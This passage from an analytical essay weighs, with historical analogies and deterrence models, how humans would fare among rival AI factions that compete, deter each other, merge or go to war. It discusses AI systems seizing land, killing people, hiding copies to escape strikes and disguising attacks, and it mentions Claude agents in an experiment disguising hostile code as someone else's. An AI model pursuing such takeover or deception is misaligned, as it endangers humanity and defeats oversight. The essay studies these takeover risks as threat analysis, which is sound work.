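Crackdowns on Mexican drug traffickers also led to violence when they weakened the group that controlled an area. Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) compares towns where the party leading the crackdown narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Close elections are partly a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow victories. Dell's evidence suggests that rival traffickers were trying to take territory from those the crackdowns had weakened. Some drug traffic also moved to other routes, and violence rose along those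 routes too.

Most of the dead were involved in the drug trade, so the killings are weaker evidence of the danger to bystanders. They also reflect the fight that follows when a monopoly weakens, rather than life under several powers that have settled into competing. People might do well under such competition and still be worse off overall if too many of them died in the fight that preceded it.

In São Paulo, by contrast, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a gang that began in the prisons, came to dominate crime. It held informal trials to settle disputes, and members generally needed permission to kill. In *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2019) used the gang's arrival in different poor neighborhoods at different times to study its effect, and found that it reduced violent crime.

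It's hard to say how much of the wider peace was due to the gang. The homicide rate in São Paulo state fell by about 70 percent between 1999 and 2010, but stricter gun laws, changes in policing and an aging population may all have contributed. The peace also depended on the gang's relations with the government. In May 2006, the PCC attacked police across the state, and several hundred people died in the attacks and reprisals.

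### What if the factions want nothing from people?

All of these powers wanted something that people provided. The officers in Aceh needed drivers to keep driving, and the groups in Congo needed miners to keep digging. The PCC sold drugs, and murders tend to bring police and scare off customers. Olson thinks hunter-gatherers, by contrast, had little reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough, beyond what he needed to live, to be worth guarding. An AI that had automated its economy could see all of humanity this way, and unlike a band of hunter-gatherers, it might have a use for all the land.

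A secure AI bloc could still be better for people while it needs them. In the village example, suppose robots will replace the villagers in five years. A secure bloc would collect 5 a year until then and then seize the tools, gaining another 30. A faction that was likely to lose the village to a rival next year would seize the tools now. The bloc's security would give the villagers five more years, which would help if they could use the time to escape or regain some power, but it would give the bloc no reason to spare them afterward.

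Competition can be harmful if people aren't the customers. In Indonesia, district officials take bribes to allow illegal logging, and loggers can choose which district to deal with. The number of districts almost doubled between 2000 and 2008. Using satellite images, Olken reports that each additional district in a province raised deforestation by about 4 percent in the same year, and by nearly 9 percent after three years. Wood also became cheaper, according to official figures. This is what we would expect from rival roads, and it helped the loggers at the expense of the forest. If AI factions competed to supply each other with land and energy, people living on that land would be in much the same position as the forest.

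People might be able to choose among AI factions for some things but need all of them for others. They might sell their labor to whichever faction treated them best, so rivalry could raise their wages. But the factions would share one atmosphere, and any of them could make it unlivable. People would therefore depend on every faction's restraint to keep the planet habitable, and rivalry could make their survival harder to secure.

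Even over wages, competition would help only those who could change sides. The drivers in Aceh had little choice, because one route had no alternative by land and the only alternative to the other included unpaved stretches that trucks could cross only in the dry season. We can add this to the model of rival roads by supposing that each traveler starts out on one road and loses 1/2 by switching. A collector would then have to charge nothing to attract the other's travelers, so both can charge 1/2, as a monopolist would. Thompson's zinc producers do better under competition because they can move away from a greedy AI. If each faction guarded its borders or destroyed the roads out, each would have a monopoly over the people in its territory.

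Olson does describe one way a deadlock between powers can permanently help ordinary people. He argues that England gained a stronger Parliament, independent courts and a Bill of Rights after 1689 because no group was strong enough to defeat all the others. In his view, this worked only because the groups were too intermixed to divide the country into small dictatorships. AI factions that depended on the same power grids and data centers might be similarly intermixed, and they might agree on laws to protect themselves from each other. But the English settlement at first gave few people the vote. Others gained it later, partly because they were worth trading with and partly because they were hard to suppress. People left out of an agreement between AI factions would probably need one of those advantages to be included.

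## How have ordinary people fared under rival states and under a single empire?

History allows the same comparison on a larger scale, because whole continents have lived under one ruler or several, often for centuries. The answer depends on whether we look at violence, living conditions or freedom, because an empire can make people safer while leaving them sicker or less free. It also depends on whether people belong to one of the rival states or live between them. Humans among AI factions would probably be more like people living between states.

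### The peace of empires

In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), the historian Ian Morris argues that conquest has made people safer in the long run. Victors absorbed the losers into larger societies, and the new rulers then suppressed killing inside them. In Morris's account, they did this because peaceful subjects were easier to govern and tax, not out of kindness.

Morris (2012), in *The Evolution of War*, estimates that violence caused 10 to 20 percent of all deaths in Stone Age societies and 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century, despite two world wars. For the Roman Empire and its contemporaries in China and India, he guesses 2 to 5 percent. Between about 200 and 1400, when empires from the Mediterranean to China kept breaking up and forming again, he guesses 5 to 10 percent.

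At the midpoints of Morris's last two ranges, an empire saves about 4 people in 100 from a violent death in each generation. Suppose the conquest that created it killed 10 in 100. The empire would need two and a half generations, or roughly 75 years, to save as many people as it had killed, and they would be different people. Morris concedes something similar when he writes that Rome killed millions of Gauls and Greeks, and that the descendants of the conquered may wait centuries to benefit.

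Morris admits that the numbers are weak because no reliable statistics on ancient violence survive. *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans* points out that nearly all the states in the usual data date from 1600 or later. The one exception, central Mexico in the century before the Spanish conquest, was about as violent as the societies without states. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found that people in non-state groups were on average no more violent than people in organized societies, according to the Scientific American article *Steven Pinker*. Others dispute that finding, so the claim that ancient empires reduced violence is plausible but far from established.

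According to an essay in Aeon, Rome was at war more than 90 percent of the time between 410 and 101 BCE. Much of that fighting built the empire, so it doesn't contradict a later peace. But the peace included slavery on a huge scale, which a count of violent deaths leaves out.

### Richer Romans with shorter bones

Skeletons provide some evidence of how healthy Romans were, because illness and hunger in childhood stunt growth. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) uses bone measurements from more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BCE and 750 CE. Few skeletons were complete, so the paper combines the lengths of four arm and leg bones into one score. The score was lowest in the late first century CE, when Rome was near the height of its power. It then rose slowly until the fifth century, when it began to rise much faster as the western empire fell.

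Income seems to have moved in the opposite direction. At the start of the first century, a family in Roman Egypt earned about twice what it needed to survive. Just before a great epidemic began in 165, it earned about four times what it needed. Official prices and wages from 301 suggest that by then families earned barely more than they needed. Romans at the empire's peak also ate more meat and fruit and lived in better houses than people before or after them.

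Jongman and colleagues think disease is the best explanation. Roman cities were crowded and dirty, and the roads and ships that made the empire rich also spread infections. But they discuss two other possibilities. The historian of Rome Walter Scheidel doubts that the economy grew as much as the archaeological evidence suggests. The skeletons may also give a misleading picture, because many Romans, perhaps especially those from richer families, cremated their dead until the first century CE. Jongman and colleagues admit that this could explain part of the pattern but doubt it explains all of it.

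It's hard to blame the decline in health on a single ruler. In Britain, the health score hardly changed between 50 BCE and 250 CE, although Rome conquered much of the island midway through that period. The later improvement also came as the population collapsed and cities shrank, so people may have grown taller because they lived farther apart. Many others had died before health improved.

Wages don't measure freedom either. Jongman and colleagues treat the rising amount slaves at Delphi had to pay for their freedom as a sign of prosperity. They infer from it that free workers were earning well, but also that demand for slaves was growing.

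### What rival states made possible

Scheidel (2020), in *Escape from Rome*, agrees that Europe never again had so much peace for so long as it did under Rome. In his view, that peace came with stagnation, since science slowed and democracy declined under Roman rule. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled much more than 20 percent. Scheidel considers this failure to rebuild the empire the most important precondition for modern economic growth.

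One reason is that people could leave. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, well over 100,000 French Protestants fled to rival states, several of which welcomed their skills. The Cato Institute's review of Scheidel's book notes that merchants could also choose among routes, which pushed down tolls. Rulers who needed money and soldiers had to bargain with nobles, cities and parliaments. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, adds that competition eliminated states whose rulers and subjects couldn't cooperate. Poland-Lithuania, for example, lost that ability, and its neighbors divided it up.

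However, the benefits took a very long time to arrive. Scheidel told Stanford University (2019) that the 1,500 years after Rome were full of conflict, and most people who lived through them never saw modern medicine or wages. Rivalry also did little for people who couldn't leave. Russian landlords tightened their hold on serfs while Russia competed with its neighbors, and traders from rival European countries forced about 12.5 million Africans onto slave ships.

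We can't rerun European history with a surviving Roman Empire. Turchin thinks such comparisons need explicit mathematical models, which Scheidel doesn't provide, but Turchin still finds the broader evidence from other divided regions persuasive. Some of the innovation in those regions was in weapons. China, for example, developed gunpowder weapons quickly when it was divided, but progress stalled when it was united. Rival AI factions might innovate quickly too, but some of their inventions would replace human workers.

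### China before and after unification

China was divided into competing kingdoms during the Warring States period, which ended when Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE. The kingdoms registered their households and conscripted peasants into enormous armies. Qin gave soldiers higher rank, and land with it, for cutting off enemy heads.

Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2005), in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, argues that peasants in the warring states of ancient China received land and better access to justice in return for service. Thinkers could also move from one court to another, and Confucianism, Taoism and many rival schools developed in this period. In Hui's account, Qin's victory ended these bargains. The peasants' gains resemble the concessions that mass armies later won in Europe, except that in China a single winner soon took them away.

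Forced labor continued after Qin unified China. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) notes that Qin began the Great Wall immediately after its victory. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, claimed that the First Emperor sent 300,000 men to the northern frontier and put 700,000 convicts to work on his palace and tomb. Sima Qian served the next dynasty and may have exaggerated. In 209 BCE, a group of conscripts delayed by rain rebelled because they expected to be executed for arriving late, and Qin fell within three years.

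A ruler without rivals had less reason to reward his subjects but still wanted their labor, and gathering so many of them in one place helped them revolt. An AI bloc might want human labor for only a few years, and it would know that gathering workers together could help them revolt.

Later Chinese empires often taxed people less than Europe's rival states did. Ko and colleagues report that taxes in 1750 averaged about 12 grams of silver per person in China and 58 in Europe, or 6 percent and 27 percent of what a person needed to survive. Europeans paid for several armies that spent much of their time fighting each other. But high taxes weren't always a sign of oppression, since the Dutch and the English paid the most and had some of the strongest representative institutions.

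The danger under an empire was that the whole of it could collapse at once. Before 1750, two wars in Europe and five in China each killed more than five million people. During the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third. The fall of the Mongol dynasty may have cut it by up to another quarter. After the Roman Empire, the Black Death was the only comparable collapse across Europe.

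These figures are rough. Official records suggest that China's population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million, because officials had lost track of many people who were still alive. Most deaths in these wars came from disease and hunger, not battle.

Ko and colleagues argue that a divided continent is sturdier because several states defend different parts of it. But China also faced a worse threat than Europe did. Its northern border lay next to the grasslands where mounted nomads lived, and even Guangzhou, in the far south, is almost as close to those grasslands as Vienna is. Nomadic attacks seem to have caused both China's unity and many of its disasters, so we can't attribute the disasters to unity alone.

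Unlike an empire with nomads at its border, an AI bloc that had eliminated its rivals would face no outside attackers, although it could still split. Having several AI powers would make people safer only if one could collapse without endangering people living under the others.

### Between France and Britain

Unlike Romans or Chinese peasants, the Indigenous nations of eastern North America were a separate, weaker party that two stronger ones both wanted to win over. From the late seventeenth century to 1760, many of them lived between French and English colonies, and both empires needed them as trading partners and soldiers.

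The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of five (later six) nations in what is now New York State, learned early that taking one side was dangerous. In the 1690s they fought France as allies of the English. French forces destroyed Mohawk and Oneida towns, while the English gave little help and made their own peace in 1697. New York officials counted 2,550 Haudenosaunee warriors in 1689 and 1,230 in 1698, although some of the missing men had moved to Catholic mission towns near Montreal.

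In 1701, the Haudenosaunee made peace with France and its Native allies in Montreal, and promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. That summer in Albany, they also asked the English king to protect a vast western hunting territory, much of which they no longer controlled. *The Ordeal of the Longhouse* (Richter, 1992) describes how pro-French, pro-English and neutral leaders kept up their own contacts, which helped the confederacy balance the two empires.

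Neutrality was never complete, but it lasted in some form for almost 60 years. The Haudenosaunee received presents from both empires and had a choice of traders. No army burned their main towns again until 1779. Jon Parmenter found in *After the Mourning Wars* (2007) that when Haudenosaunee fighters joined opposite sides, they usually avoided killing each other.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that stronger parties will talk to each other far more often than to a weaker one. Among the French, English and Haudenosaunee, the pattern was closer to the reverse. Haudenosaunee diplomats regularly visited Albany and Montreal, while the French and English governors seldom met, and a reply from London or Paris could take months. The Haudenosaunee also had relatives in both camps. People trying to balance two AI factions would have none of these advantages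 if the factions could negotiate in seconds.

The French around the Great Lakes were too few to give their Native allies orders. Richard White argues in *The Middle Ground* (1991) that the French and their allies created shared customs because neither could get what it wanted from the other by force. If an ally killed a Frenchman, the French wanted to execute the killer, while the allies expected to make amends with gifts or captives, so they worked out compromises. The French governor kept his influence by giving presents and settling his allies' quarrels.

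More recent historians give the French a smaller role. Michael McDonnell (2015), in *Masters of Empire*, argues that the Odawa and their relatives largely set the terms around the strait between Lakes Huron and Michigan, and drew the French into their own conflicts. Pekka Hämäläinen (2022), in *Indigenous Continent*, argues that Native nations controlled most of North America for centuries after Europeans arrived. If they are right, the nations bargained well largely because they were powerful themselves, and the rivalry further improved their position. That makes this history less encouraging for people who hope to gain leverage from AI rivalry.

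Rivalry also got people killed. In the late 1740s, a Miami leader named Memeskia welcomed British traders to Pickawillany, a town in what is now Ohio. In 1752, Odawa and Ojibwe fighters allied with France destroyed the town and killed him. This was an example of the denial motive, since France wanted to keep the Miami from siding with Britain.

Weaker parties sometimes blocked each other too. In *Slavery, the Fox Wars, and the Limits of Alliance* (2006), Brett Rushforth argues that France's allies captured Meskwaki people and gave them to the French as slaves partly to prevent a French-Meskwaki alliance.

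### After one rival left

The last war between the British and French empires in North America produced a clear commitment problem. The Delawares and Shawnees of the Ohio Valley had fought for France, but in 1758 British and colonial officials promised to keep settlers out of their land. Most of the Ohio nations then stopped helping the French, who blew up their main fort in the region and retreated within weeks. The British built a much larger fort on the same site, and settlers followed.

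France surrendered Canada in 1760 and gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans, in 1763, without consulting the Native nations that lived there. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back on giving them presents and selling them gunpowder. He considered the presents bribes, which Britain no longer had to pay.

Many Great Lakes and Ohio nations went to war with the British in 1763 and captured eight of their forts. Gregory Evans Dowd's *War under Heaven* (2002) argues that they were fighting over status as well as goods, because the British treated them as subjects instead of allies. Some also hoped to bring the French back. During the war, British officers at Fort Pitt gave Delaware envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital, though historians disagree about whether this spread the disease.

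Britain restored the presents and made peace over the next few years. It also banned settlement west of the Appalachians, a policy ministers had started planning before the war. So the nations could still win concessions without a second empire to turn to, because fighting them was expensive for Britain. But settlers ignored the ban. In 1768, the Haudenosaunee, who had the best access to Britain, sold it a huge area south of the Ohio River that Shawnees and others used for hunting.

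The American Revolution created a new rivalry that divided the Haudenosaunee. American troops burned about 40 of their towns in 1779, and Britain's peace treaty of 1783 didn't mention its Native allies. British officials in Canada courted the Great Lakes nations for another three decades. White ends his account in 1815, when that rivalry no longer gave the nations much leverage. By then, Americans mostly wanted their land. In 1830, Congress authorized the president to move eastern nations across the Mississippi.

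The nations therefore lost leverage because they had fewer rival powers to choose from and the remaining power had less use for them. If an AI faction won a war after its robots had replaced human workers, humans would lose leverage in both ways almost at once.

### Rivals who agreed first

In Africa, European rivals settled some of their disputes before most of the people affected had a chance to bargain. Fourteen governments met at the Berlin Conference from November 1884 to February 1885, and no African ruler took part. The governments agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on rules for claiming new territory along the coast. They also promised to protect the inhabitants' welfare.

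Around the same time, the powers recognized King Leopold II of Belgium's claim to the Congo. His agents took hostages and killed people to force others to collect rubber. Violence, hunger and disease may have killed millions, although nobody had counted the population beforehand. The promise made in Berlin did little for the Congolese, who had no means to enforce it. After a long protest campaign abroad, Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908.

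European governments drew many of Africa's borders after the Berlin Conference, in separate treaties and on the ground. The conference itself did not draw most of the continent's borders. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) finds that existing African states often influenced where the borders ran. European powers also kept competing, and the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II bought rifles from several of them before defeating Italy in 1896. A partial agreement among AI factions might leave people similar chances to influence its terms or get weapons from rival factions, but only if they could still fight.

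European powers largely avoided fighting each other over African territory in these years, while conquering most of the people who lived there. We can't blame all of the conquest on coordination, since the powers rushed to seize land partly to keep it from one another.

### Rulers who needed subjects

Around 1230, some advisers at the Mongol court reportedly wanted to clear the farmers out of northern China and turn their fields into pasture. Another adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the ruler, Ögedei, that the farmers were worth more alive because they could pay taxes in silver, silk and grain. The story comes from Yelü Chucai's admirers, who may have exaggerated his influence. His argument worked because Ögedei wanted what the farmers produced, so it would not work on an AI that could produce everything itself.

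Morris's explanation for the peace of empires has the same weakness. In his account, rulers stopped their subjects from killing each other because they wanted taxes. An AI that needed no taxes might guard its power lines and ignore a massacre nearby. The limits on rulers that Scheidel describes also depend on rulers needing people. A king had to bargain with people whose money and service he couldn't replace, and those who fled to a rival state were useful to it.

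Conquerors also had the same biological needs as their subjects. The Mongols needed clean water and air, and no emperor could gain by making the Earth uninhabitable. After each disaster in China, survivors could farm the same land and have children, and the population eventually recovered. This history gives little reason to expect that humanity would recover under AI systems that can run in places where people can't live.

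An empire could also fall after its ruler died. China's First Emperor died in 210 BCE, and his dynasty collapsed a few years later when his heir couldn't control it. Scheidel observes that every empire eventually broke up unless it became a nation state. An AI can copy itself and doesn't need an heir, so people under a merged AI bloc couldn't count on outliving it, although it might still break apart for other reasons.

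Other findings don't depend on rulers being human. Britain broke its promise to the Ohio nations once they could no longer turn to France, and an AI could do the same to people who had helped it win. Rival AIs, like rival states, could also divide territory without asking its inhabitants, or attack a town because it trades with the enemy. The Haudenosaunee example is harder to apply to AI, because their gains depended on both empires needing them for decades. If robots could replace human workers within five years, people would have to win concessions much faster.

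## Could rival AI systems deter one another without fighting or merging?

The American and Soviet governments remained rivals for about forty years without open war between them. AI factions might end up in a similar standoff. People would then live among several armed and hostile powers, with no victor or AI bloc in charge.

### When waiting beats attacking

A first strike is most tempting if it would leave the victim unable to hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formula. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's means of retaliation, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* what the attack itself costs. If waiting is worth nothing, attacking pays only when the value of winning is greater than

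(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. With a 90 percent chance of disarming the rival, an attack is worthwhile if the value of winning is more than about 12. With a 10 percent chance, that value has to be more than 910. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike.

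*Strategic Preemption* argues that the threat of retaliation does not restrain a race to AGI, because the winner would be too dominant for anyone to strike back. But this assumes the winner has a very large lead. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear submarines and mobile missiles even from a superintelligence.

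An AI faction that hopes to own galaxies wouldn't be deterred by the loss of a few data centers. Retaliation would have to threaten the faction's existence. Suppose it does, and let *s* be the share of the prize the faction expects to end up with if it waits. If it values every share in proportion to its size, it attacks only when

*π* > *s*.

If a failed strike would leave the attacker with nothing, two equal factions that each expect half the prize will hold back unless a strike has a better than even chance of success. If the attacker would still keep 40 percent of the prize after failing, any chance above one in six would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly note that in their model, an AI will attack with any chance of success if it would lose nothing by failing.

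The share *s* can also fall suddenly. A faction with a 20 percent chance of disarming its rival would wait if it expected to get half the prize by waiting. If it learned that the rival was about to pull far ahead and leave it with only a tenth, it would attack. A false report would have the same effect, so each side needs reliable information about what the other is building.

Deterrence between rival AI systems may be hard to achieve. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count planes or missiles, and that a faction might not know a rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of a country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, which its rival mistakes for a bid for superintelligence. Each side may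 also fear that such a mistake is about to lead the other to strike, and try to strike first.

However, more transparency doesn't always make a standoff safer. A faction that knows exactly where its rival keeps its weapons can destroy them more easily. Transparency helps when it shows a faction that its rival isn't about to leap ahead, without revealing how to disarm that rival.

### Surviving long enough to deter

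A standoff also requires each power to survive the other's rise. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this depends on whether the rival's defense is ready before the leader's attack. Their two numerical cases treat both readiness times as uncertain, each following a bell curve.

With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defense time of 3, the attack is ready 57 units of time before the defense on average. The standard deviation of that difference is only about 3.3 units, so the rival has practically no chance of finishing its defense first. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defense time, the defense is ready 12 units before the attack on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The attack is ready first only 0.3 percent of the time.

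Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect defense against computer attacks to be slow at first. Suppose a system has 100 weak points, each equally likely to be found, and attacker and defender each find one. The defender is safe only if both found the same one, which has a 1 percent chance. But if the defender has repaired 95 of them, the attacker's one discovery is useless 95 percent of the time. So heavy investment on both sides may eventually favor defense.

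Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attacks. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, an attack takes four months and a defense takes three. An AI that knows it leads can be sure of winning. If it thinks it is equally likely to be behind, it has only a 50 percent chance of winning, and if it is behind, its rival could destroy it first. Having more rivals also discourages attacks. An AI with an 80 percent chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 33 percent chance of beating them all, if the outcomes are independent.

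But the model assumes that a finished defense works forever. If factions keep inventing weapons, each new weapon might restart the contest. Suppose this happened every month, with a 0.3 percent chance each time that the attack came before the defense. The chance of one side eliminating the other would be about 3.5 percent within a year and more than 80 percent within 50 years.

### A plan for states

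The best-known proposal for a standoff over AI is about governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival's AI project heading for dominance would sabotage it, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and if necessary with strikes on data centers or a wider war. States that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. One trigger for sabotage would be thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Under the proposal, states would also discuss these limits, allow inspections and build data centers away from cities.

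Critics doubt that states could detect a violation in time or stop it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while an AI project can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Sabotage could itself provoke a war. In 2018, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

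*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. When players act out an AI race between the United States and China in exercises, the two sides often sabotage each other's projects and both continue more slowly. MIRI also sees a circular problem with inspections. States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to punish violations, but they need inspections to detect those violations.

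It is also unclear why the threat would make anyone stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

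In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these dangers come from the AI race and would exist without MAIM. They also think critics compare MAIM too closely with nuclear deterrence. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on surviving an attack or on knowing who carried it out. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can check each other's compliance.

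In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. Delaney thinks lasting stability would depend on verification.

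Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, propose other sources of stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want AI projects to stay vulnerable because they most fear a project that nobody can stop.

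### When the AI systems do the deterring

States can try to keep their AI projects vulnerable to attack while protecting their weapons. AI factions would find this hard because the same data centers might run a faction's research, its forces and the AI itself. A faction could therefore mistake an attack meant to slow its growth for an attempt to kill it, which makes the lower steps of the MAIM ladder more dangerous.

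A faction could protect itself by hiding copies. A rival that attacked and missed one would risk retaliation if that copy controlled weapons or could get some. But a hidden copy might also be working to give the faction an advantage over its rivals. The more a faction relies on hiding to survive a first strike, the less its rivals can trust an inspection.

AI systems might make more credible threats than human leaders. A president whose country has already been destroyed may see no point in retaliating, whereas an AI might be able to commit to it irrevocably in advance. That would strengthen deterrence if the AI's sensors were reliable, but with unreliable sensors it would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

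Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because its public would rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world. A misaligned AI has no voters to restrain it, but its goals might make it cautious. An AI that would get 99 percent of what it wants from half of what is at stake would risk that half only for a strike with a better than 99 percent chance of success. An AI that always wants more would accept much worse odds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AI systems that, like the first, have limited goals.

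Identifying the attacker also matters more for AI factions than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in their reply, because factions would threaten to retaliate as well as to sabotage. If there are only two factions, the victim can guess who attacked, but if there are five, one could disguise its attack as another's and provoke retaliation against the wrong rival. Claude agents in Anthropic's software experiment have already disguised hostile code as someone else's.

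### What people would get from a standoff

A standoff would give people time, and possibly some bargaining value as coalition partners. It would also keep the factions expanding their industry. If it lasted decades, even growth far slower than in the earlier examples of a race would become a problem. Suppose industry on Earth used 20 terawatts and grew by 10 percent a year. After 50 years it would use about 2,300 terawatts, and its waste heat would warm the planet somewhat more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would. After 65 years it would use about 10,000 terawatts. To prevent this, the factions would have to limit industry on Earth or move it into space, and deterrence alone gives them no reason to do either for our sake.

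Factions that didn't dare attack each other's data centers might fight over mines, ports or power plants elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war with each other, but they backed opposing sides in wars that killed millions of people in Korea, Vietnam and other countries. An AI faction that didn't care about people would accept such a war even more readily, as long as it didn't threaten the faction's survival.

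Accidents could end the standoff even if every faction wanted it to last. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. AI factions might have only seconds to make such a judgment. They might make fewer mistakes than people, but factions built in similar ways could misread the same signal at the same moment.

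Small yearly risks also add up. At 1 percent a year, the chance of war over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it is about 5 percent, and at 5 percent it is about 92 percent.

Nobody knows which of these rates is closest for AI factions, and the nuclear record is weak evidence even about nuclear states. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 percent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would have had about a one in five chance of reaching 2026 without one. The rate might also fall as rivals learned to manage crises. If it started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the chance of war would be about 18 percent over 50 years and would barely rise after that. But the Cold War powers usually had years to adjust to a major new weapon before the next one arrived, and AI factions might have only months.

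### Would they use the time to merge?

The factions would have a strong reason to end the standoff by agreement. Suppose each would lose a tenth of the prize on average in a war. If the risk of war were 1 percent a year, each faction would lose an average of a thousandth of the prize for every year it waited, about five million times what an AI without rivals would lose.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly set bargaining aside, because a weaker AI has little reason to make concessions to a leader that could still gain by attacking it afterward. A standoff weakens this commitment problem, because the harm from retaliation would outweigh what the leader gained by attacking. It also gives the factions time to work out how to check a joint successor, time that Clifton fears they won't have in the early years.

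Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence among states will lead to inspections and then to enforceable agreements. Among AI factions, inspections could prevent false alarms, but they could also build the trust needed for a merger. A merger would make people safer from war but leave them facing a single AI bloc that no longer needed them as allies.

Suppose that each year of a standoff between AI factions brings a 1 percent chance of war and a 5 percent chance of a merger. The standoff would last about 17 years on average. After 50 years, there is about an 80 percent chance that the factions have merged, a 16 percent chance that they have gone to war, and a 5 percent chance that the standoff still holds. If the yearly chance of a merger were only 1 percent, the standoff would last about 50 years on average, but it would be as likely to end in war as in a merger.

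## How would an AI war end, and could humans recover from it?

If AI factions go to war, one of them may win, and people would then have to live under its rule. The factions may instead damage each other so badly that none is strong enough to rule, in which case people might have a few years to stop AI systems from regaining their strength.

### When one faction wins

A war with a victor would leave one AI in charge of everything, as a merger would. War may therefore lead to the same order the factions could have reached by agreement, but kill people along the way. Suppose that either ruler has a 50 percent chance of sparing the people still alive when it takes over. If the factions merge, each person has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If a war kills 40 percent of people first, that chance falls to 30 percent.

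However, a victor's values may differ from a compromise among all the factions, so the victor may be more or less likely to spare people. To make up for the deaths in this example, it would have to spare the survivors 83 percent of the time.

War could also delay the day when a single AI takes control. Suppose the AIs would otherwise merge within a year, and the merged AI would then either kill everyone or let them live out their lives, with equal probability. Someone with 40 years left to live could expect about 20 more. If a war killed 40 percent of people at the start and the victor was equally likely to kill or spare the rest, the war would have to last about 28 years to give people as much time on average. A war that long seems unlikely between factions whose strength doubles every month or even every year, because a small lead would soon become decisive. But the calculation leaves out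 anything people might do with the extra time to regain control.

The factions might also agree to divide the world and never merge. Compared with that outcome, a war won by one faction would kill many people and end whatever people gain from having several powers. The division could still collapse into war later, but if it had a 50 percent chance of leading to an equally deadly war within people's lifetimes, it would still halve the expected deaths.

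The winner of an AI war may not stay united. After Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE, his generals fought each other for decades and split his empire into rival kingdoms. Copies of a victorious AI might lose contact with each other during a long war, redesign themselves in different ways, and become enemies once they had no one else to fight.

A narrow victory may be more dangerous for people than a crushing one. Redwood Research expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of humanity, because they would find it harder to secure power while many people are alive. A victor that had lost nearly all its machines might need human workers to rebuild, but they would also be a greater threat to it. It might kill anyone who could organize a revolt, while sparing a few people with skills it needed, such as running a power plant.

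### When nobody wins

If the factions exhaust each other, humans could recover only if enough people survived, with food and the knowledge to produce more. The war would also have to damage the machines more than it damaged people, and there could be no outside faction ready to take over. People would still have to stop the remaining machines from regrowing.

In the earlier table of invented numbers, humanity had a 25 percent chance of recovering after an exhausting war. If recovery requires all four conditions, each would need about a 71 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, to produce that figure. If each had only a 50 percent chance, the chance of recovery would be about 6 percent.

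A war may not harm machines and people equally, because some weapons harm only one of them. An engineered disease would leave data centers intact, though they might fail later without human workers. Attacks on computer networks and chip factories would hurt machines most, but people also need electricity and working water pumps. If machines were a thousand times as powerful as humanity before the war, and the war cut their power to a thousandth of its original level and humanity's to half, the machines would still be twice as powerful as humanity.

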